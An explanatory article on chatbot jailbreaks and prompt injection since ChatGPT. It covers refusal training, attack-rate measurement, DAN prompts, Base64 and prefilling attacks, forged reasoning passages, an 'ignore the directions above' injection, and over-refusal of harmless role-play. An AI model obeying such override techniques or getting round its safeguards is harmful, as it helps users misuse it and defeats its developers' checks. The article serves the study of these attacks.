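# Jailbreaks and prompt injection in chatbots since ChatGPT, and whether adversarial training can stop them

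## How does a chatbot refuse a request, and how is an attack on it measured?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost all well-known chatbots have run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. The companies that run chatbots want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with breaking into someone's email, and ChatGPT's users immediately began looking for ways around its refusals. A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its training or filters should prevent. *Prompt injection* is a different attack, in which a model treats untrusted text, often from a web page or an email, as an instruction, against the intent of whoever deployed or uses the model.

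### One stream of text

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, say, or a fragment of a rarer one. Software cuts the input into tokens and hands the network the resulting list. The network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities by the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the network again on the longer list. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. A chatbot produces every answer this way, and a refusal is an answer like any other: a run of tokens along the lines of "I can't help with that", drawn one at a time.

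At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. At a higher one the draw varies more, which is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. The formula also never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. (Operators often drop the least likely tokens before the draw. That does rule out some continuations, but for being improbable, with no regard to whether they are harmful.)

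A developer who builds a product on a language model usually starts the list of tokens with a *system prompt*, text that gives the model instructions, such as what name and tone to use and which subjects to avoid. The user's messages and the model's earlier answers come next. If the chatbot can search the web or open a mailbox, the pages and emails it retrieves also go into the list.

Special marker tokens show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, so the network has some information about who wrote what. But the markers are also tokens, and commands arrive in the same list as all other text. Nothing in the computation forces the network to obey the developer's text and treat the text of a web page only as information. Developers train their models to treat the two differently, and testing is needed to find out how well that training works.

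### Two layers behind "the filter"

A chatbot can refuse a request through two separate mechanisms, one inside the language model and one around it. People often call either one "the filter".

The model itself learns to refuse some requests through *safety training*, which is a form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the method that ChatGPT inherited. The method starts from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that continued text well but followed instructions unreliably. People first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate them. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same prompt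 and marked which they preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to give new answers a numerical score, called a reward, and a reinforcement-learning procedure used the scores to adjust the model towards answers that people would rate highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To teach refusals, a developer includes requests that the model should turn down, with demonstrations that decline them and raters who prefer the answers that decline.

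InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs from it only by the fine-tuning on human data. This training changed the numbers inside the network so that, after certain requests, the tokens of a refusal became much more probable than the tokens of an answer. Nobody added a list of forbidden subjects or code that inspects the request and stops the program. Whether the model also refuses a harmful request that no trainer thought of depends on how the network generalises from its training examples. It can also generalise too broadly and refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called *over-refusal*.

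Repairs to such a system differ from repairs to ordinary software. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model, for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, the company reported that the model had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewording the system prompt of its chat service, and left the proper correction to the training of future models.

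Repeating a request many times also shows that refusal is a learned tendency, since a coded rule would give the same result every time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 whose weights are public. Asked once, with no trick, the model gave a stock refusal to all 50. The researchers then sent each request 100 times in its original wording, at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. For half of the requests, another language model scored at least one of the 100 answers as harmful help. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. The researchers suggest calling this "probabilistic suppression", meaning that safety training makes the harmful answer rare without excluding it. They offer that as a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes may be incoherent text wrongly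 scored as harmful help, and the model is small and old.

Current models refuse far more reliably, but developers still report refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra credits the improvement to new safety-training techniques. It says the company also trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so whether the model refuses a request may depend on the account that sends it.

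*Safeguard classifiers* are separate models around the chatbot that check what goes in or what comes out, and can block it. OpenAI's account of Astra lists them as a separate layer, between the model's trained refusals and a slower layer that looks for abuse after the fact. Some classifiers read the text of the conversation. Others, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, work on the numbers that the chatbot's network computes while it processes that text. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes "probes" that inspect the material a tool returns before the model acts on it, and another classifier that can stop a dangerous action before it is carried out, so an attacker has to get past both.

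Users can't easily tell which layer blocked a request. The difference matters when judging whether a training method works, because the complete product may block an attack even if the model's training contributed nothing. Safeguard classifiers are also learned models that make errors, and how well they resist determined attackers is a separate question from how well the chatbot's model does.

### Whose attack, and who judges it

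One successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. Researchers need a number to say how large the weakness is or whether a later model has a smaller one, and that number means little without a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. An attacker typing into a public chat window and one with a full copy of the model's weights can get very different results against the same model.

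*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for jailbreaks more formally. It consists of a criterion for which answers count as a success, a distribution of the harmful requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. A real test can only approximate these, using a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and a *judge* in place of the criterion. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model.

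Anthropic calls the threat model behind several of its tests of Claude Opus 5 "deliberately permissive". The attacker may tune the attack on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each, whereas most real attackers don't know the exact set-up they face and risk detection when they keep trying. The test results therefore don't predict how often attacks succeed in daily use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's published figures, which count successful attempts in test environments.

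The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. A target is a harmful request that the attacker wants answered or a scenario that the attacker wants to subvert. The rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three models and scored the answers in several ways. One of the eight translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one of the three models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

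Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a test will show on average is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one system and towards missed successes on the other, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. A reader would conclude that one system is safer, and would be wrong.

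### One try and a hundred tries

The larger trap is the one hidden in the words "of attempts, or of targets". Suppose that an attack works once in 100 tries, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 tries all fail is $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. In general, for a success probability $p$ per try and $k$ independent tries, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. The same model facing the same attack has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 63% per target, and both figures are correct. For an attacker who needs only one success and can try all afternoon, the second is closer to what matters.

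Published comparisons have mixed the two up. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that credited its own method with 89% and a rival method with 31%. The 89% counted a request as broken if the method succeeded with the best of 392 sampled answers, and the 31% rested on a single answer per request. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time would reach 98%. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model. (The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were quite tame, so the comparison is a loose one.)

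Real attempts are not independent, however, and their results can differ greatly from what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a Claude model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card gives figures for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the measured rate for each target with the rate expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

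| Prompt injection test | Success per attempt | Tries per target | Formula, per target | Measured, per target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's comparison | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use, no added safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) | Anthropic |

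The measured rate is lower every time, probably mainly because targets differ. If an attack never works on nine of ten targets but works on the tenth in 10% of tries, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, as in the worked example. After 100 tries on each target, the attack has almost certainly succeeded against the tenth but none of the others, so the rate per target is 10%, not 63%. The computer-use result for Claude Opus 5 follows this pattern, with about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario.

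How the risk grows with repeated tries also depends on the model under attack. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attacks on leading models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over all the requests, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because a long tail of requests hardly ever succeeds on a single try. One small model, Llama 3 8B, lacked this tail and did not follow the power law. Where the tail exists, a test that stops after ten tries can miss much of what an attacker would find after a thousand.

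The simple formula also omits two opposing effects. Attackers learn from their failures, so their later tries are better, but a company that notices a run of suspicious attempts can close the account. The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken also don't always move together. When Anthropic switched on its probes for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The difference may be due to chance, but the same change could be reported as progress or as a setback, depending on which rate is used.

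Image recognition models faced hostile inputs years before ChatGPT, and the best-tested defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answer to each attack. Can the same method stop jailbreaks and prompt injection in chatbots? If it only makes them rarer, how much rarer, and does the gain last once attackers know about the defence and can keep trying?

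## How did users get ChatGPT to break its rules, and why did it work?

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on November 30 and acknowledged in the same post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. It used a classifier called the Moderation API to catch unsafe text, but expected the classifier to miss some of it and to flag some harmless text. OpenAI also said that rewording a question, or simply sending it again, could change the answer. In its example, the model might claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. Refusals had the same weakness, so users had reason to keep trying.

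OpenAI asked the public to report ChatGPT's failures and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It said it was particularly interested in harm that could arise in ordinary use, but many users deliberately attacked the system instead.

By the end of ChatGPT's first day, users had found several ways past its refusals, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Users asked for forbidden material as a scene in a story, a poem or an actor's lines. Some told the chatbot that it was in a special mode for improving its filters, and others asked for examples of how a badly behaved model would answer. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the details to make a novel accurate, and Mowshowitz already saw signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards. He concluded that if a model has a capability, people will find a way to use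 it, and that no amount of tuning its output will remove the capability. A day's worth of screenshots can't establish that, because the defences might have failed only because they were new.

Four days after ChatGPT launched, the programmer Willison (2022) was already treating attempts to get ideas for crimes out of the chatbot as a game, in *A new AI game*.

### DAN and its successors

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces the best-known jailbreak of those months to a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", an AI to which the usual rules did not apply. The post rose to the top of the site's ChatGPT forum, and other users copied and built on it. Speaking as DAN, the chatbot said the CIA had killed President Kennedy and gave an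 exact minute when AI would outgrow human control. The prompt made ChatGPT willing to make such claims, but it did not make its answers more accurate.

Within days some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking the chatbot to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points for stepping out of its role and would cease to exist when the points ran out. Users can't switch ChatGPT off, but many reported that the threat worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, gave the Post an explanation that doesn't require the model to feel fear. Language models generate plausible continuations of text, and it is plausible that a character threatened with death would give in.

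Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates DAN 5.0 to February 4 and two more versions, DAN 6.0 and a shorter one called SAM ("Simple DAN"), to February 7. By then ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN for Vice's reporters, but it refused the two forbidden requests they made to the character.

Users and reporters said OpenAI was closing loopholes, but no one outside the company knew exactly what it was changing. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either outlet. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. An update might consist of new safety training, a reworded system prompt or a stricter classifier. Some apparent fixes may have been chance failures. If a prompt works only seven times in ten, a user who runs into one of the failures may well suspect a change.

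### Players, protesters and researchers

Early reporting suggests that most people who wrote jailbreaks were not criminals. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes a loose community of anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and professors. Its most visible member was Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. Walker similarly wanted to see whether the restrictions were as strict as they seemed.

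Others jailbroke ChatGPT in protest. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as the chatbot's political bias, and that he hoped to help programmers by showing them the model's failures. Vice argued that the supposed bias was mostly moderation working as intended, since the jailbroken chatbot produced racist arguments and endorsed violence.

Some wanted to test the safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, carried an account by writers who had begun in December 2022 to probe ChatGPT's guard against bigotry. They got it to generate hateful material about women and Jews several times over, and thought the ease of it should alarm OpenAI. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a lighter purpose, as Metz reports. He used a jailbreak to extract a forecast for a college basketball tournament, which the chatbot had resisted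 giving. (It picked Gonzaga, which did not win.)

OpenAI answered the protesters and the jailbreakers differently. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 16, 2023) addressed complaints about biased and offensive answers and promised users more control over the chatbot's behaviour and the public more say in its rules. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently sent prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that one reason for releasing the models was "democratized red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. He also wrote that the company was considering paying people who reported weaknesses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had stricter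 limits. A role-play prompt that had worked easily on the original ChatGPT model worked only occasionally on GPT-4.

### A year of shared prompts

News stories pick out the jailbreaks that worked. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a broader record, with 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord chat servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The people sharing them had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks, and a manual check of 400 sampled prompts found these labels reliable.

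The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user produced 36 jailbreaks in 250 days. Members of some Discord groups asked each other not to share prompts on public sites, and one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Jailbreaks also reportedly appear in underground services that offer language models for malicious use, but a collection of openly shared prompts can hardly measure that trade.

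To test how well the prompts worked, the researchers grouped them by similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and tried each combination five times, for 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer gave the help requested, rather than just describing the subject. The table shows the share of successful attempts on three versions of GPT-3.5, identified by date. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

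| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best single jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

With no jailbreak (the first column), the March model answered 41% of the questions, because the list includes requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which it hardly ever refused. On political lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. The average across all questions therefore makes the prompts look both more successful and less important than they were. On questions about illegal activity, which the model usually refused, the jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the best prompt reached 100%.

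Some time between the June and November versions, most of the prompts stopped working, and 39 of the 55 fell below a 10% success rate. The November model refused even sums like 1 + 1 when the researchers put one of the disabled prompts in front of them, so OpenAI had probably made it react to the prompts rather than the questions. Consistent with this, rewording the prompts helped. Misspelling 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average rate recovered less, reaching at most 38.8% under the rewordings the researchers tried. The defence therefore did more than block a list of exact texts, but a few misspellings could still weaken it badly.

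One highly effective prompt stayed online for "over 240 days", a figure often repeated in accounts of the study, but the researchers did not measure how long it kept working. They did test prompts of this kind on three fixed versions of a model. The prompts worked on the March and June versions and mostly failed on the November one. Reddit users, however, reported that DAN stopped working within days. Those users were on the ChatGPT website, which may have had extra filters, while Shen and colleagues sent their prompts directly to the model. Chance refusals may also explain some of the difference.

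### Role-play, disguise and small steps

Nearly everything in these collections belongs to a few classes, and attackers mix them freely.

*Role-play* gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which the rules don't hold, and DAN is the standard example. Shen and colleagues also found prompts that invented a special developer mode, placed the request inside a simulated computer, or set up two characters, one of whom always contradicted the well-behaved one. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories, so they are hard to filter out by subject without also blocking many people who only want to play.

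*Disguised requests* keep the meaning of a request but change how it is written. The attacker may translate the request into a language that is rare in the training data, write it in a simple code, misspell it, or replace the revealing words with synonyms or split them into pieces. The model has to be able to decode the request, and even then it may not answer it, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests.

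*Gradual persuasion* spreads the request over many turns. The conversation starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden topic in steps, each of which looks like a small addition to what the chatbot has already said. The earlier answers go back into the model's input, so each successful step becomes part of the text that the next answer continues. A classifier that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Early studies barely cover this class. Shen and colleagues collected self-contained prompts, and the most influential analysis of 2023 listed multi-turn attacks as an open question.

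People without special training can write jailbreaks too. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing jailbreak prompts by strategy and observed 92 people with different backgrounds creating their own. It then used that material to build a prototype that writes jailbreak prompts automatically.

### Trained to help and trained to refuse

The analysis just mentioned, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), proposed two reasons why safety training fails and tested both by building attacks based on them.

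They call the first *competing objectives*. A chatbot's network has learned to continue text in a likely way, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. For most inputs these go together. A jailbreak creates an input where they don't, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or writing something very unlikely. The conflict is visible in the quantity that the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, ChatGPT's sibling model, tried to maximise, which in simplified form is

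$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answers that people would rate highly, including proper refusals, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model as it was before this stage. The last term rewards $\pi$ for giving high probability to ordinary text $x$ from pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. The middle term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities $P$ lies from another set $Q$:

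$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. Only the first term reflects safety, and it also reflects helpfulness. Training finds a compromise among the three terms, and an attacker looks for inputs where that compromise leads the model to break its rules.

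In one of the simplest attacks of this kind, the user tells the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The instruction looks harmless, and the model complies because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. In the text the model learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically almost never go on to refuse, so the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer. Users applied the same technique in the DAN prompt, which instructed the chatbot to start its answers with the character's name.

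The second reason is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including codes, rare languages and odd formats, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in plain language. The model can therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data using letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it.

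The researchers tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set held 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the developers knew about requests like these when they trained the models. The attacker could use only the chat interface. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted it as a success if it addressed the harmful request, without grading its accuracy. The table shows some of the success rates, with controls that change only the feature thought to make each attack work.

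| What the attack did | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: prescribed a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Forbade the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules turned round | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Control: only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Best combination of several methods | 94% | 84% |
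| At least one of 28 attacks worked | 100% | 100% |

The controls support the explanation, though they covered only 32 requests. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded with seven requests and the neutral greeting with two. Neither worked on Claude, so this comparison can't show whether the explanation holds there. The evidence for the combined attacks is stronger, because the researchers repeated them on 317 requests they had not looked at beforehand. The best combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

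Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the test failed on it. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format, so the training blocked some legitimate uses too. Other classes of attack still worked, and an attacker who could choose from a list of 28 methods got an answer to every request.

The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was much easier to fool with role-play than GPT-4, but it was almost immune to Base64 because it couldn't read the encoded text. When given Base64 prompts, 3% of its answers were harmful and 91% were unclear. GPT-4 could read Base64, which gave it a weakness that its predecessor lacked. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem on their own, because every new ability gives users another way to make a harmful request. They argue for "safety-capability parity",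 meaning that a model's safeguards should be about as capable as the model itself, since a simple filter can't judge a message it can't decode.

Both ideas are still used, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, applies them to jailbreaks of models that also accept images. But they remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude and called their own confirmation indirect, and the two categories are so broad that it is hard to think of a jailbreak that fits neither. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood, and tries to explain them more precisely by sorting attacks according to which parts of a model's training they exploit. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation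 by combining techniques that a model withstands one at a time, on the reasoning that the combined input would fall outside anything safety training had covered. The paper presents its results as confirmation, and the combined attacks of 2023 had already suggested the same conclusion.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly at the first few tokens of its answer, which is why the opening matters so much. They compared versions of two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with and without safety training. They ran both versions of each model along the same harmful answers and measured the divergence, defined above, between their probabilities at each token. The divergence was large at the start and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful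 answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the version without safety training would have.

A little probability theory shows why ordinary tests miss this. Let $x$ be the request and $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$ the tokens of a harmful answer. The probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\cdot P(h_2,\dots,h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training lowers the first factor to one in a million and leaves the second at 0.9. The product is then less than one in a million, so the model will look safe in any test that starts from the request. But an attacker who can supply $h_1$ bypasses the first factor, which leaves a probability of 0.9.

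Two experiments supported this. When the researchers made models without safety training begin their answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate of harmful answers to 330 requests fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Those few words had nearly the same effect as safety training. The researchers then gave the safety-trained Llama the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called *prefilling*. It continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40 tokens. Prefilling requires control over the start of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, and some companies have offered it to developers. A user of a chat website has to persuade the model to start its answer that way, which is what the prescribed opening and the DAN label do.

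Training produces this pattern because it gives the model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Human demonstrators write refusals that start with the first word, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then changes course. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. The finding also helps explain why asking again works. If safety depends on a few early tokens, randomly sampling a different token at one of those positions can be enough to let a harmful answer through, which fits the "probabilistic suppression" that Nguyen and colleagues later proposed.

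Qi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens, and trained the safety-trained Llama further on these, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks that varied the temperature and similar settings had worked on 54.9% of the 330 requests with the original model, but worked on only 11.3% after the extra training. The model was rated slightly less helpful in general, winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

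This is a simple form of adversarial training. The result is encouraging but calls for caution, because the prefilling test closely resembled the training examples. Attack strings found by computer optimisation, which did not appear in training, still succeeded on 18.4% of the requests, half the previous rate. The researchers also did not let an attacker study the new model for weaknesses.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirmed this pattern but found that safety training can reach beyond the first few tokens, depending on how developers do it. The paper measured how strongly training lowers the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. With a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect largely faded after the opening. A staged version of this training had an effect 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged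 over three models, and made the models more resistant to prefilling.

A model deep in a harmful answer still carries information that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations at various points in an answer and found only a weak sign of harmful content at the ordinary tokens. When the researchers inserted the marker tokens that normally open the chatbot's turn, the activations at those markers clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer the longer the answer had run. Standard training fails to connect this information to a refusal once the answer has begun.

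Developers can also remove the prefilling feature. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it reported in the system card that prefilling sometimes elicited harmful behaviour. By August 2026, as Willison notes, Anthropic had dropped the feature from its models starting with the 4.6 generation, but the older Claude Haiku 4.5 still had it. Researchers had recently used prefilling and a plain request to make Haiku copy out hidden reasoning produced by a stronger Claude model.

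### Persuasion in 2026

Users can still argue a chatbot into breaking its rules, though personas like DAN have lost much of their importance. A 2026 paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a jailbreak that imitates the private reasoning many current models write before they answer. The attacker adds a passage in that style to the request, stating that the rules allow it for some absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt. Models including gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, could treat the passage as their own conclusion and comply. The jailbreak worked mainly because of the passage's style. When the researchers reworded the passages without changing their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

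The jailbreak with the largest consequences that year consisted essentially of asking Claude Fable 5 to read a body of code and repair the flaws, with no trick of this sort. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not comply selectively at such short notice, so it cut off all its customers that evening. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison, the government's letter gave no details, but officials had told Anthropic of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, as opposed to universal, which would open up a model for almost any request.

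Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report behind the order and described the test. The testers took programs with security holes, some already known and some planted for the test, and asked the models to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it did. In several more manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Such a script has to trigger the hole, so it may also be useful to an attacker. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report to get her opinion, and she said the company was not paying her. The government's reasoning is known mainly through her account and Anthropic's, the two detailed ones available.

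If their description is right, this looks like a clear case of mismatched generalisation, because the model could do the task whatever the testers called it but refused only under some names. Moussouris disputes that it was a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she thinks nobody can train that ability out of a model without making it worse at fixing bugs.

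## How does prompt injection differ from a jailbreak?

On September 11, 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out, Riley Goodside, who was posting experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, asked the model to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a certain taunt as the translation, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning before the sentence that it might contain directions meant to trick the model and that the model must translate it anyway, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

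GPT-3 should have answered with a French sentence about disregarding directions. Its taunt was harmless and broke no safety rule, but GPT-3 had followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack the next day and explained why it mattered. Developers were already building products by adding a customer's text to their own prompt and sending the result to GPT-3. A customer could use such a product for another purpose or make it print the developer's prompt, and Willison gave an example of a prompt exposed this way.

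The first public victim was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on September 15, which used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to any post about remote work. By putting instructions in their posts, people got it to publish its prompt, an accusation that a US senator was the Zodiac Killer, and a threat to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This took no programming knowledge, and Willison noted that week that people could copy an attack they had seen working and adapt it in plain English.

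### The repair that databases have

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. To look up a customer, a carelessly written website puts whatever name the visitor typed between quotation marks in a prewritten command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. A visitor can use this to delete the whole table of customers.

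Programmers can fix this properly with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database always treats the name as a value, never as a command, whatever characters the name contains, so the fix also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

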